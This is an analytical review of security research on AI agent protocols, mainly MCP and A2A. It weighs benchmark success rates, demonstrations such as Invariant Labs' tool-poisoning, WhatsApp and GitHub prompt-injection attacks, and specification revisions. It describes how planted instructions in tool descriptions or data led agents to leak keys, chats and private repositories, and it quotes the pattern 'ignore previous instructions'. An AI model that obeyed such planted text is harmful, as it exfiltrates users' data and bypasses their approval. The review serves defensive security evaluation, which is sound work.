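The reported success rate for cross-server attacks doesn't match AttestMCP's default setting, which is user approval. The attacks succeeded 8.7% of the time with AttestMCP, the same rate as when all data flow is blocked, but the paper's other table gives 31.7% for user approval. Maloyan and Namiot say their measurements assume users review every request carefully, which could explain a low rate but not two different rates for the same setting. If they actually tested AttestMCP with data flow blocked, the setting that reduced attacks also prevented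 more than a third of the tasks from being completed.

The overall rates of 52.8% for plain MCP and 12.4% for AttestMCP also can't both come from the same weighting of the table. An overall rate should be a weighted average of the rates for the four kinds of attack listed, and any weights that give 52.8% for plain MCP give at least 13.8% for AttestMCP, slightly above the reported figure.

More importantly, the paper reports only the combined effect of AttestMCP's five parts, so it's unclear which of them made attacks less successful. A certificate or an authentication code can't detect text planted in an honest server's data, as Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge. Yet the success rate of attacks through planted text in resources fell from 47.8% to 18.4%, and they don't explain why. They also didn't test attacks designed to get around AttestMCP, and a malicious server with a valid certificate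 would still pass its checks.

AttestMCP ran as an added layer in the client. This weakens the paper's claim that only a protocol change can help, because a host could already label sampling requests and ask for approval of data flows. The certificates and authentication codes do need a common standard. There is also a case for making the approval step a MUST, since some host developers won't add it voluntarily.

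### Results on newer models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o date from 2024, so the rates that Maloyan and Namiot measured may not apply to later models. Newer models are still vulnerable, however. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 25 types of attack against MCP agents, using the same surrounding software for each model. The average success rate was 64.4%, ranging from 44.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 81.6% for Grok 4.3, with GPT-5.5 at 67.5%.

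COPEX has no direct-call group, so it can't show whether MCP raised these rates. The rates varied by 37 points across models, more than the 26.4-point difference that Maloyan and Namiot attribute to MCP, although the two studies tested different attacks. DNS rebinding, however, succeeded against all nine models because it redirects the connection without passing anything through the model.

A model's ranking also depends on the attack. In *TrustShiftProbe* (2026), attacks that moved from one tool to another never succeeded against GPT-5 but succeeded 54.8% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8. A Claude model had the lowest average in COPEX, so neither benchmark alone reliably shows which model is safest.

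The best recent evidence that protocol design makes attacks more likely to succeed comes from WebMCP, a related standard that lets web pages offer tools to agents. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three newer models. Most attacks that relied on persuasive tool descriptions succeeded less often on the newer models, with one falling from 35% to 17%. Two attacks that exploited how WebMCP registers tools succeeded every time on the older models and 94% and 100% of the time on the newer ones, so better models are unlikely to fix that weakness. These results don't transfer directly to MCP, where tools come from servers that someone has chosen to connect.

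*Weighing the Envelope* (2026), however, cites research in which the scaffold, the software that runs a model as an agent, explained only 0.5% of the variation in results. This evidence is indirect because a scaffold isn't a protocol, but if the surrounding software usually matters so little, it would be surprising for MCP alone to double the success rate of attacks.

### Calls to the wrong provider's tool

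Anbiaee and colleagues tested the narrower claim that MCP lets a client call an attacker's tool when the user meant a legitimate one. In their scenario, a bank's assistant must authorize a payment through an approved provider. The client is connected to that provider's server and to an attacker's server, and both offer a tool with the same name. The attacker can add a server to the list the client uses but can't break into the host or intercept its traffic.

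The researchers tried several rules for choosing between the two tools and ran each condition 100 times.

| Rule for choosing a tool | Condition | Calls to the attacker's tool |
|---|---|---|
| First server in a fixed list | Legitimate server listed first | 0 of 100 |
| First server in a fixed list | Attacker listed first | 100 of 100 |
| First server by file name in a registry folder | File order favors the legitimate server | 0 of 100 |
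| First server by file name in a registry folder | File order favors the attacker | 100 of 100 |
| Description that best matches the task | Legitimate tool has the more trustworthy description | 0 of 100 |
| Description that best matches the task | Attacker's tool has the more trustworthy description | 100 of 100 |
| Description that best matches the task, with ties broken at random | Descriptions identical | 52 of 100 |

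Most of these numbers follow from the selection rules. A client that always picks the first server will pick the attacker's whenever it comes first, so repeating the test 100 times adds no information. The result of 52 is about what a coin toss would give. The researchers wrote the selection rules, and the paper doesn't name a language model in the test setup, so the percentages don't estimate how often Claude Desktop or Cursor would pick the attacker's server.

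The experiment does show that MCP leaves the client to choose between tools with the same name, and that some plausible ways of choosing are unsafe. This is a gap in the protocol, but a host can close it. The client can identify the server behind each connection, so the host could let the user assign payments to one server and ignore tools with that name on other servers. The July 2026 recommendation to distinguish such tools, for example with a prefix, would help if the user or the model can tell which prefix to trust.

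Anbiaee and colleagues suggest binding each tool to its provider with a certificate or signature. As with signed Agent Cards, this would help only if the host could determine which signers to trust. A host with a list of the bank's approved providers and a reliable way to identify each server could choose correctly even if the tools were unsigned.

### A comparison that would settle the question

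A better experiment would separate the protocol from the host and the model by running the same attacks, on the same current models and tools, in four setups:

| Setup | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Direct function calls | The rate without MCP |
| MCP, with exactly the same text reaching the model | The effect of how MCP software carries out the model's calls |
| MCP, with the context as real hosts assemble it | The further effect of how hosts present tools and results |
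| MCP, with user approval for data moving between servers | How much of the risk a host can remove by itself |

The researchers would need to publish the full context from each run, use several independently built hosts and report task completion alongside attack success. They should test MCP's sampling feature separately, because it has no equivalent in direct calls. If attacks succeeded more often only in some hosts, those hosts would be the cause. If they succeeded more often in every host that followed all of MCP's requirements and recommendations, that would be strong evidence against the protocol.

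This experiment would hold the number of tools constant, so it would not measure any risk MCP adds by making it easier to connect more tools, including tools written by strangers. Maloyan and Namiot surveyed 127 installation guides for MCP servers and found that 73% included instructions to run code directly from GitHub without verifying it. Even if each attempt at an attack is no more likely to succeed, many more attempts can do more damage. Measuring this effect would require data on how many outside tools people connect with and without MCP, and on how many of those tools are malicious.

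## Which threats rest on demonstrations and which on wider evidence

Researchers support their claims about agent protocols with six kinds of evidence, which differ in what they can prove.

| Kind of evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the text | A rule is missing, vague or optional | Whether software makes up for the gap |
| Counterexample in a formal model | A series of steps in the model leads to a bad result | Whether the model matches real systems |
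| Laboratory demonstration | The attack worked at least once on real software | How often it works and whether anyone uses it |
| Measured attack success rate | How often a fixed set of attacks works in one setup | How often attackers try, and how a new attack would do |
| Survey of deployed servers | How common a weakness is among the servers examined | Whether anyone exploits it |
| Recorded incident | Something went wrong outside a laboratory | How common such cases are |

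A demonstration proves possibility and not frequency, because the researchers choose the setup and can keep rewording an attack until it works. The number of successful attacks in the world depends on two quantities:

successful attacks = attempts × success rate

A benchmark estimates how often the attacks it includes succeed, not how often criminals try them. An attack that works 1% of the time succeeds about 1,000 times if criminals try it 100,000 times, while one that works half the time succeeds about five times if they try it ten times.

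### The first tool-poisoning demonstrations

Invariant Labs, a company that sells security software for agents, published the first well-known demonstrations in *MCP Security Notification* on April 1, 2025. In the first experiment, the researchers connected the code editor Cursor to a hostile server with a tool that adds two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions for the model to read a configuration file and a private login key and pass their contents along in an extra input. Cursor's agent did so. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog didn't show the full input, so the user couldn't see the stolen key.

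In the second experiment, Cursor was also connected to a trusted email server. The hostile tool's description contained false instructions for sending email, and the agent sent every message to the attacker, even when the user specified a different recipient. This variant, known as tool shadowing, can work without the agent calling the hostile tool.

Three weeks later, a second security company, Trail of Bits, described a similar attack in *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025). The poisoned description contains an instruction for the model to forward the whole conversation when an ordinary phrase such as "thank you" appears.

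*MCP Safety Audit* (Radosevich and Halloran, 2025) often appears alongside these posts, but it first tested whether Claude 3.7 and Llama-3.3-70B would use ordinary MCP servers to do harmful things when asked directly, such as adding a backdoor to a startup file. Claude refused when the command was encoded but carried out a plain-text version while noting the risk. Llama refused only when the request contained openly hostile words, such as "steal".

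They then planted instructions in a file that the user had added to a searchable database. Claude retrieved the file, collected the user's access keys and posted them to a company Slack channel. This prompt injection came through data and needed no poisoned tool. The attack was easier because the user had told Claude to search the database for a topic and act on what it found.

### Success rates for poisoned descriptions

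Later studies repeated such attacks often enough to count successes.

| Study | What the researchers tested | Success of poisoned descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* | Four hosts with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro; five runs per combination | 0% to 100% |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* | Ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.21% on average; 0% to 66.89% by model |
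| Huang and colleagues | Seven clients, most of them running Claude Sonnet 4.5; four attacks | 5 of 28 combinations fully unsafe, 7 partly |
| Yang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPSecBench* | Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI with GPT-4.1, and Cursor; 15 runs each | 100% on all three |

The results vary so widely partly because the researchers counted different things as success. Zhang and colleagues ran real tools and then checked the agent's workspace, for example to see whether the agent had altered protected data. MCPSecBench uses a broader test, in which an attack succeeds if it causes any violation of the paper's own security rules.

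The number of distinct attacks tested also matters. Fifteen successes in fifteen runs show that one attack works reliably, although the true rate could be as low as about 80%, but they don't show that a differently worded attack would work as well. With Li and Gao's five runs, a single result moves the rate by 20 percentage points. They present their trials as evidence of feasibility, not as estimates of a general success rate.

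Some patterns hold across studies. Li and Gao found Claude Sonnet 4 easier to steer through tool descriptions than GPT-4o in most hosts. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap, with rates of 66.89% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.62% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. But GPT-4o-mini was not safer in general, since it obeyed 91.8% of tool results made to look as if they came from the user, while GPT-5 obeyed 0.33%.

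Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable because they are better at using tools and following instructions. GPT-5 is a large exception in their data. It completed 84.33% of its ordinary tasks under attack, the second-highest share, but across all attack types, attacks against it succeeded 37.17% of the time, slightly below the average of 40.35%.

There is also weak evidence that newer models resist attacks better. Li and Gao used an addition tool much like Invariant Labs' original, and Claude Sonnet 4 read the private file in every run on all four hosts. When Huang and colleagues tried nearly the same attack in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused in Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue. But the example was famous by then, and a model may learn to recognize a famous example without resisting new ones. The 100% attack success rate against the later Claude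 Opus 4.5 in MCPSecBench is another reason for caution.

Huang and colleagues infer that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Four of their five fully unsafe results came from Cursor, but Cursor ran on its default mix of models while most of the other clients used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their test therefore can't separate Cursor's weaknesses from those of its models.

MCPTox is a benchmark of 1,312 poisoned-tool cases built on 45 live servers. Of the 20 agents tested, OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest attack success rate, at 72.8%, and every model refused less than 3% of the time.

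All of these models are now outdated. The newest broad results, from COPEX, average many types of attack, so they don't include a separate rate for tool poisoning. Newer flagship models have also replaced two that COPEX covered, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Identifying a trend would require running the same set of attacks, plus some new ones, on each new generation of models.

### Definitions that change after approval

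A rug pull through a tool's description, changed after the user has approved the tool, has two steps that need different evidence.

In the first step, the new description reaches the model without a new approval. Whether this happens depends on ordinary software, so one careful demonstration is enough to establish it for a given version of a client. Invariant Labs described the problem in its first post and demonstrated it six days later in *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025). The hostile server offered a fact of the day when the user installed it and switched to a poisoned description the second time it started. The researchers report that some clients showed the description at first, but none of them told the user when it changed.

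Li and Gao found that when hosts fetch a server's latest descriptions, for example after a restart, they don't check the new text. Common installation commands can also download the newest version of a server every time it starts.

In the second step, the model obeys the new text, which is tool poisoning. In MCPSecBench, the whole attack succeeded in 93.3% of runs on Claude Desktop and Cursor and in 73.3% on OpenAI's platform. These are the only success rates for this threat among the studies in the table above. They cover one attack on three platforms, but the first step is so mechanical that the finding probably applies to any client that doesn't compare descriptions over time. Invariant Labs recommends making that comparison by storing a hash of the approved description.

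### Tools with the same name

Anbiaee and colleagues tested identically named tools with selection rules they wrote themselves. Li and Gao tested a real host, Cursor, by connecting it to two servers that each offered an email-sending tool. They used OpenAI's logs to compare the tool the model chose with the tool Cursor called. Cursor always called the first tool in its list, even when the model had correctly chosen the other one.

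This is strong evidence about that version of Cursor, whose developers acknowledged the behavior and classed it as a functional issue. It also shows that a better model isn't always the remedy, because the model had made the right choice. Zhang and colleagues measured a related attack in which a hostile tool has nearly the same name as a trusted one and returns a false error containing instructions. Its average success rate was 14.62%, the lowest of their twelve attack types.

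### The WhatsApp and GitHub demonstrations

In the WhatsApp experiment, once the user had listed their chats, the changed description could make the agent copy the message history into an outgoing WhatsApp message and send it to the attacker's number. The approval dialog appeared to show a short greeting, because the stolen text was so far to the right that the user had to scroll to see it. Running the hostile server in a sandbox wouldn't have prevented this, since its code did nothing harmful.

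A second version needed no hostile server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions, and the agent leaked contact details after reading it. The wording from the first experiment failed here, so the researchers adapted it to look like part of the server's data. Reports of successful demonstrations usually leave out such failed attempts. The initial failure is only slightly reassuring, because a real attacker can also keep trying.

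Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) followed in May with the GitHub demonstration. Anyone can file an issue (a public comment or bug report) on a public GitHub repository. The researchers planted instructions in such an issue and asked Claude 4 Opus to look through the repository's open issues. The agent read the user's private repositories and published some of their contents in the public one, including the user's salary and plans to move abroad. Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each tool call by default, but the researchers note that many users choose to allow them all.

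The researchers did all of this on repositories they had set up for the purpose. They attribute the problem to the agent system as a whole and say GitHub's server code had no flaw. A press report, heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, accurately calls the attack a proof of concept.

Measured success rates for this kind of attack, in which a non-malicious tool returns instructions written by an outsider, vary as much as those for tool poisoning. Zhang and colleagues found an average of 20%, with no successes against five of the ten models they tested and 75% against DeepSeek-V3.1. MCPSecBench reports 33.3% for Claude Desktop, 26.7% for Cursor and zero for OpenAI.

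In August 2025, GitHub began scanning MCP tool calls that involve public repositories for secrets such as access tokens (GitHub, 2025). This blocks one common route for stolen credentials, but it probably wouldn't have stopped the demonstration, because a scan for secrets like tokens is unlikely to recognize a salary.

### How demonstrations become "incidents"

Some later descriptions make these experiments sound like attacks on real victims. The NSA lists both among risks that "have been identified and/or exploited in the real world". The "and/or" keeps the statement true, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that criminals had used both. The NSA cites only Invariant Labs for each.

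The agency makes clear that the WhatsApp case was a demonstration by researchers, but doesn't do so for the GitHub case. It also blames the GitHub case on "malicious or compromised tools", although the tools were trustworthy and the harmful text came from a public issue.

*MCPThreatHive* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) departs further from the original account. It lists the GitHub demonstration under "Real-world incidents" and says the demonstration made it possible to take private data from other users' sessions, but the data came from the researchers' own demonstration account. The paper's other example is a vulnerability in mcp-remote, a connection program, for which it mentions no victims.

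The AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, also holds a copy of the original post as *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). All three places where the case appears trace back to one experiment, so they are not separate pieces of evidence.

A vulnerability record can establish that a flaw existed without showing that anyone used it. One example is OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* (2026), which covers a flaw in a WhatsApp MCP server that let callers send messages and extract files without logging in. This flaw is unrelated to Invariant Labs' experiment.

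### Surveys of available servers

In June and July 2025, Li and Gao collected 67,057 listings from six public registries. They scanned the code of servers from four of those registries, and their tool could extract tool definitions from about 31,000 listings, some of which point to the same server.

An analysis of 31,000 servers flagged 833, or about 2.7%, as having exploitable code. A manual check of 41 flagged servers found four false alarms. Only 18 servers, about 0.06%, had suspicious tool descriptions. Most were openly labeled teaching examples, and five told the model to use another tool without any apparent ill intent.

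These results suggest that plainly worded tool poisoning was rare in public registries in mid-2025. But the scan could easily have missed subtler cases, because it searched for words similar to "ignore previous instructions" and for attention-grabbing labels. It also examined each server only once, so it couldn't detect a description that changed later.

Huang and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 1,899 open-source servers, in which Hasan and colleagues reported a much higher tool-poisoning rate of 5.5%. The two rates, neither of which counts attacks, differ almost a hundredfold. The choice of servers alone can't explain so large a gap, so the two teams probably used different criteria to distinguish poisoned descriptions from pushy ones.

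Li and Gao's evidence on ownership is firmer because it depends less on judgment. Four of the registries mostly list links to code on GitHub. In 212 cases the linked GitHub account no longer existed, so a stranger could register its name and put a hostile server at the same address. In another 304 cases the owner had renamed the account, and a stranger could claim the old name. Together these make up about 1% of the listings in those registries. Li and Gao also found nine GitHub access tokens that owners had accidentally published in example configurations, five of which still worked. They don't report that anyone had exploited these weaknesses.

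Listings are also a poor measure of use, since a registry may contain thousands of servers that nobody runs and a single flawed server can have thousands of users. Knostic's count of servers on the open internet comes closer to measuring deployment, but it doesn't show which servers held anything sensitive.

### Recorded incidents

The clearest case of a malicious MCP server in real use is postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email through the Postmark service. In September 2025, Koi Security reported that a new version secretly copied every outgoing email to an address controlled by the package's author. Earlier versions had worked as advertised.

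The case resembles a changed tool definition, because users already trusted the package before it became malicious. But the author changed the code, not the description. The theft didn't require a model to follow malicious instructions, so neither a more resistant model nor a check on descriptions would have prevented it. The case confirms that malicious packages and automatic updates are dangerous, but it provides little evidence about how often tool poisoning works.

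Two other cases, the exploited login check in LiteLLM and the leak between customers at Asana, also involve ordinary software. In all three cases, the failure lay in code that ran the same way every time. Investigators can confirm this kind of failure most easily because the faulty code remains available for inspection.

### A2A, ANP and Agora

There is less evidence for the other protocols, and it is more theoretical. For A2A, most of it comes from reading the protocol's text and from formal models. Zheng and colleagues' software tests used an SDK that appears to predate A2A 1.0, and Mahapatra's measurements used simulated servers.

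The incidents that do appear in this literature come from elsewhere, such as the 2022 Medibank breach, which happened before A2A existed.

Evidence for threats to ANP comes mainly from the protocol's documents and from formal models, and evidence for threats to Agora comes mainly from that protocol's design. Developers can use this work to identify missing safeguards, but not to measure how much harm has resulted.

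### Why missing reports don't prove safety

The lack of reported incidents involving agent protocols offers little reassurance, because victims may well not notice an attack or report it. In Invariant Labs' email experiment, the user's log showed only trusted tools, and the wrong recipient appeared only in the details of the tool call. In the WhatsApp experiment, the data left through the victim's own account. A company might later discover that someone had used a stolen key without learning that an agent had leaked it.

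Sparse logs, one of the NSA's concerns, make attacks harder to trace. A hostile server can also change its description briefly or only for a few chosen users, which leaves investigators little evidence. A company that does trace an attack may prefer not to publish the details.

If few companies let outside agents into their systems, a new protocol will have few incidents however weak it is, and the number could rise quickly as use grows. A lack of reported incidents would be stronger evidence of security if it came with figures on how many systems were in use, what their operators logged and how thoroughly anyone had looked for incidents.

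The table gives the strongest kind of evidence for each threat among the studies and incidents discussed so far. A threat near the bottom isn't necessarily less dangerous.

| Threat | Strongest kind of evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious packages | Recorded incident | postmark-mcp, 2025 |
| Broken login checks | Recorded incident | Exploited flaw in LiteLLM, 2026 |
| Leaks between customers of one server | Recorded incident | Asana, 2025 |
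| Servers open to the internet | Survey | Knostic's count of exposed servers |
| Exploitable server code, including request forgery | Survey | Li and Gao; BlueRock Security |
| Registry links that strangers can take over | Survey | Li and Gao |
| Tool poisoning | Measured success rate | Zhang and colleagues; MCPSecBench |
| Tool definitions changed after approval | Measured success rate | MCPSecBench, on three platforms |
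| Instructions in data or tool results | Measured success rate | Zhang and colleagues; MCPSecBench |
| Lookalike tools | Measured success rate | Zhang and colleagues; also a test of Cursor by Li and Gao |
| Attacks that spread between MCP servers | Measured success rate | Maloyan and Namiot, on models from 2024 |
| MCP data leaked to an A2A agent | Measured success rate | Mahapatra, on simulated servers |
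| Context injection and lost identity in A2A | Counterexample in a formal model | Lotfi and colleagues |
| Harmful text or excessive delegation through ANP | Counterexample in a formal model | Zheng and colleagues |
| Confused deputy in MCP logins | Reading the text | Attack steps in MCP's own guidance |
| Bad-faith negotiation in Agora | Reading the text | Anbiaee and colleagues |

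## What the specifications changed and which criticisms remain

MCP's four revisions since its release fixed many of the weaknesses that researchers found in logins and connections. They did much less to address untrusted text, so a poisoned tool description can reach a model under the current specification much as it could under the first. A2A 1.0 also tightened logins and access to tasks but changed little about delegation.

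### MCP's revisions up to November 2025

The first revision of the MCP specification, 2024-11-05, gave remote servers no standard way to identify a caller. The 2025-03-26 revision added an optional method based on OAuth, which would let an invoice server, for example, reject unknown callers and tell one employee from another.

The 2025-06-18 revision of MCP tied each token to one server and separated MCP servers from the login services that issue tokens. It also introduced elicitation, which lets a server request information from the user during a call, but a hostile server can use this feature to request a password.

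In Model Context Protocol's changelog for the 2025-11-25 revision, three changes correspond to known attacks:

- Clients can request extra permissions when an operation needs them, which limits the damage from a stolen token.
- Servers must refuse a request with an invalid Origin header, a standard defense against DNS rebinding.
- A client can identify itself by the web address of a document that describes it. Under dynamic client registration an attacker can register any name, but publishing a document at a well-known company's address requires control of that address. A proxy still has to ask for consent to each client, or the confused-deputy attack works as before.

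The same revision expanded sampling by letting servers include tools in their requests. Eight months later the maintainers deprecated the whole feature.

### How MCP tied tokens to one server

Suppose a company's login service issues tokens for its invoice server, and the bookkeeper also connects the assistant to a remote currency converter that an attacker runs. Before June 2025, MCP didn't require clients to name the server for which they wanted a token. An attack could run as follows:

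1. The converter directs the client to the company's login service.
2. The bookkeeper logs in, and the service issues a token. The request didn't mention the converter, so the service can't tell that the token will go to an outsider.
3. The client sends the token to the converter.
4. The attacker presents it to the invoice server. The token is genuine and current, so the server returns the invoices.

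Since the 2025-06-18 revision, clients have had to use Resource Indicators, an OAuth extension. The same attempt now goes differently:

1. The converter again directs the client to the company's login service.
2. The client includes the converter's address in its request. The login service can refuse because it doesn't know that address, or it can issue a token that names the converter as its audience, the server meant to receive it.
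3. The client sends this token to the converter.
4. The attacker presents it to the invoice server, which finds another server's address in the token and rejects it.

According to the Model Context Protocol changelog for that revision, the rule is meant to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens. A malicious server may still obtain a token, but it can't use that token anywhere else. Separating servers from login services made the rule more necessary, because a server now tells clients where to log in.

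MCP's token audience check works only if the client, the login service and the server all support it. If the login service ignores the server address in the client's request, the token has no audience to check, and a server that enforces the rule must reject legitimate clients too. Its operator then has a reason to turn the check off. The official Python and TypeScript SDKs have also contained flaws that broke MCP's token rules.

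A company whose MCP servers skip audience checks has been breaking the protocol's rules for more than a year, but some accounts wrongly date the requirement to July 2026. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) lists the checks among the consequences of that month's revision. *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* warns that this mistake can distort a security team's priorities.

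### The removal of sessions and the opening handshake

Before July 2026, a Model Context Protocol (MCP) client began by exchanging version and feature information with the server. A remote server could then issue a session identifier, which the client had to attach to every later request. According to MCP's final changelog, both the initial exchange and the identifier have been removed. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of a server can answer it.

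The reasons for the changes were mostly practical. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) proposal to remove the handshake cites scalability, reliability and simpler implementation. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) explains that MCP never defined how long a session lasts. ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one until the user closed the program. A server that stored a shopping cart in the session could lose the cart before the next call. Clients also couldn't safely reuse a list of tools, because a server could offer different tools in each session.

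Removing sessions ended session hijacking at the protocol level, but largely as a side effect. Alexander does cite a reported weakness in MCP's Python SDK, but he uses it to argue that state handles, which replace sessions, don't introduce a new class of vulnerability. The SDK looked up a session by its identifier without checking who had opened it, so any logged-in user with a leaked identifier could take over the session.

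Handles are more exposed than session identifiers in one respect, because they appear as ordinary text in the model's context and the chat history. Session identifiers traveled in a header that the model didn't need to see. Alexander therefore advises servers to check the handle against the caller's identity on every call. Servers without logins can't make this check, so their handles should expire and contain at least 128 bits of randomness. Alexander calls these measures guidance because the protocol has no concept of a handle and so can't enforce rules about them. The best-practices document does, however, forbid servers with logins from relying on the handle alone.

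Kale argues that planted text, for example in a support ticket, can now give an attacker a valid handle. A stolen handle is useless by itself if the server makes the recommended check. But planted text can also contain an instruction for the model to use a different handle belonging to the same user, such as one for another set of invoices. The request would be permitted, and the server couldn't detect that the user never wanted it.

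The revision also forbids servers from varying their tool lists by connection or changing them as a side effect of another call. Lists can still change over time or according to the user's permissions, and a hostile server can ignore the rule. Servers now state how long clients may reuse a list, but the changelog lists no new requirement for clients to compare a tool's new description with the one the user approved.

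### Limits on requests from servers

Earlier revisions of the Model Context Protocol allowed a server to send sampling or elicitation requests unrelated to what the user was doing. The protocol's *Require Server requests to be associated with a Client request* (2026) requires every such request to be part of a call from the client, which had previously only been recommended. The working group gave four reasons: simpler connections, a clearer user experience, a smaller attack surface and consistency with existing practice. Its scan of GitHub found only one repository that sent these requests outside a client call, and it belonged to the proposal's author.

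*Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Roth and McCaffrey, 2026) then replaced the way servers request input from users, mainly to save money. Companies often run several copies of a server behind a load balancer, which distributes requests among them. Under the old design, one copy could send the user a question and the load balancer could deliver the answer to another. The copies needed expensive shared storage to match answers to questions.

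The server now ends the call with a reply that lists what it needs, and the client repeats the call with the answers. The final changelog confirms this design. A server that follows this design can ask a question only in response to a request, so the limit no longer depends only on a rule about when to send messages. But the hostile converter can still ask for a password as soon as the model calls it.

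### Deprecated features

The final revision deprecates more than the release candidate's announcement did. That announcement, published in May, listed sampling, logging and roots (the feature that lets a client tell a server which folders to use) as deprecated (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The final changelog adds dynamic client registration to the list. It also formally deprecates two sampling options that let a server ask the host to include context from that server or from every connected server.

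Removing a deprecated feature takes a separate proposal as well as the twelve-month wait, so the revision planned for March 2027 should still include sampling. Maloyan and Namiot's criticisms of sampling still apply to hosts that support it. The maintainers suggest that servers call a model provider directly, which keeps a hostile server from writing prompts for the host's model. But an invoice server that does this sends data to a provider it chooses, without the review that MCP recommends for sampling.

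The maintainers recommend sending logs to standard error output or using OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. The revision also documents standard names for trace identifiers, so a company that keeps records can follow one call from the host through the server to whatever the server calls next. It still doesn't require anyone to keep records, and the NSA had criticized the lack of such a requirement.

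### Changes to logins

The May announcement counted six authorization proposals. The final changelog lists three, and the other three mostly document or clarify existing behavior.

The most important change addresses mix-up attacks between login services. Lauber (2026), in *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses*, considered two established defenses. A client can use a different redirect address for each login service, or each service can name itself in its response. The first doesn't work with the client documents that MCP now recommends, because they are static and can't list an address for every service, so Lauber chose the second. Clients MUST check the name if it is present, but login services only SHOULD include it, since many don't yet. According to the May announcement, a future version will expect clients to reject responses without the name.

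The second change prevents a client from using credentials from one login service at another. Clients MUST store credentials by issuer and register again if a server moves to a different login service.

The third requires a client that uses dynamic registration to state its application type. AWS counts this among five security improvements, but it is mainly a compatibility fix. The maintainers introduced it because login services often mistook desktop programs for websites and rejected their local redirect addresses.

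Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* endorses all six proposals but identifies four gaps. A token identifies the host application, not the agent that decided to act. Permissions may control access to a server but not which tools an agent can call there or with what inputs, so an agent meant only to read a ledger might also be able to transfer funds. The last server in a chain doesn't receive the identity of whoever started it, and nobody has to record why a call was allowed. Tigera, which sells a product that fills these gaps, argues that a protocol shouldn't fill them. As with A2A, that argument is weakest for chains that cross company boundaries.

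### New risks in the July 2026 revision

In *The New MCP Specification*, written for Akamai, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri credit the release candidate with ending session hijacking and unsolicited prompts, but they also describe five areas of new risk.

They also credit it with requiring strict OAuth 2.1 and eliminating older login methods, and SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) repeats this claim. The final changelog contains no such change. MCP's authorization rules already used OAuth 2.1, and Kale, writing after the release, still describes MCP as requiring no authentication by default.

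The most serious new risk comes from state that the client holds for the server. Suppose the bookkeeper asks an invoice server to delete three drafts, and the server requires confirmation first. It sends the question with a string called `requestState`, which records the drafts and the current step. The client returns the string with the answer. A malicious client could alter it to skip the confirmation or substitute other invoices.

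Roth and McCaffrey had acknowledged this danger in their proposal. According to *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026), the final specification requires servers to treat the `requestState` string as if an attacker controlled it, and to protect it against tampering whenever it affects authorization, access to resources or business logic. Zavodchik and colleagues object that MCP doesn't prescribe a method for this protection. Körbächer confirms that developers still choose the format, the handling of keys and the policy on repeated use.

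The official Python SDK supplies much of what the specification leaves open. As Model Context Protocol's *request_state* documents, its standard server encrypts the string by default and rejects it after ten minutes. It also checks that the same user is repeating the same call with the same inputs. There are three limits:

- A client can send the same string twice within ten minutes, so a payment or deletion that must happen only once needs its own check.
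- The check on the user works only if the server has logins.
- The default key belongs to one running process. A company with several copies of a server has to give them a shared key, or one copy will reject strings from another.

The second risk arises because web requests now repeat the method and tool name in headers, so that a load balancer can route them without reading the whole message. An attacker could get past a filter by naming a harmless tool in the header and a dangerous one in the message. Model Context Protocol's *HTTP Header Standardization for Streamable HTTP Transport* (2026) requires any server that processes the message to reject the request if the two don't match, and the release candidate already included this rule. The attack could still work when a filter sits in front of an older server that doesn't compare them, so the proposal recommends that such filters reject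 requests from older versions of the protocol.

Developers can also have a tool's inputs copied into headers, where proxies and logging systems can read them. They SHOULD NOT do this with passwords or personal data, but they could still expose either by mistake.

Zavodchik and colleagues also warn about `_meta`, a field for extra information where a client could claim to be an administrator. This danger is less new than they suggest, because clients have always been able to lie in a tool's inputs. A server that grants access based on a client's unverified claims has an implementation flaw under any revision of the specification.

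MCP Apps, an official extension, lets a server supply an interactive panel, such as a form, for the host to display. If an attacker can store a script in the data that a panel shows, the script may run when another user opens the panel. Hosts must confine the panel to a sandbox, which should protect the rest of the application, but the script can still display a fake login form or send out data visible in the panel. The maintainers note that hosts can review panel templates in advance and that a panel's actions need the same consent as tool calls, but neither measure stops a user from typing a password into a convincing fake login form.

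The last risk is that a client starts a resource-intensive background task and disconnects while the server keeps working. In the final design, the server decides which calls become background tasks, and MCP already requires servers to limit the rate of tool calls. Developers can therefore prevent this, but they have to set the limits themselves. The maintainers also removed the command for listing tasks because, without sessions, they could not safely restrict the list to the right client.

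### A2A 1.0 and later work

A2A, by contrast, added a command for listing tasks in version 1.0. Previously, a client that lost its task identifiers also lost access to the work, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The new list is safe only if the operator has set the access boundaries correctly, which is what the dispute over A2A's authorization rules is about.

A2A already allowed signed Agent Cards in version 0.3, released in July 2025, before version 1.0. The foundation connects signing to threat modeling by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that had warned about forged cards. The foundation's account describes the finished feature, so it doesn't establish that the warning led the maintainers to add it.

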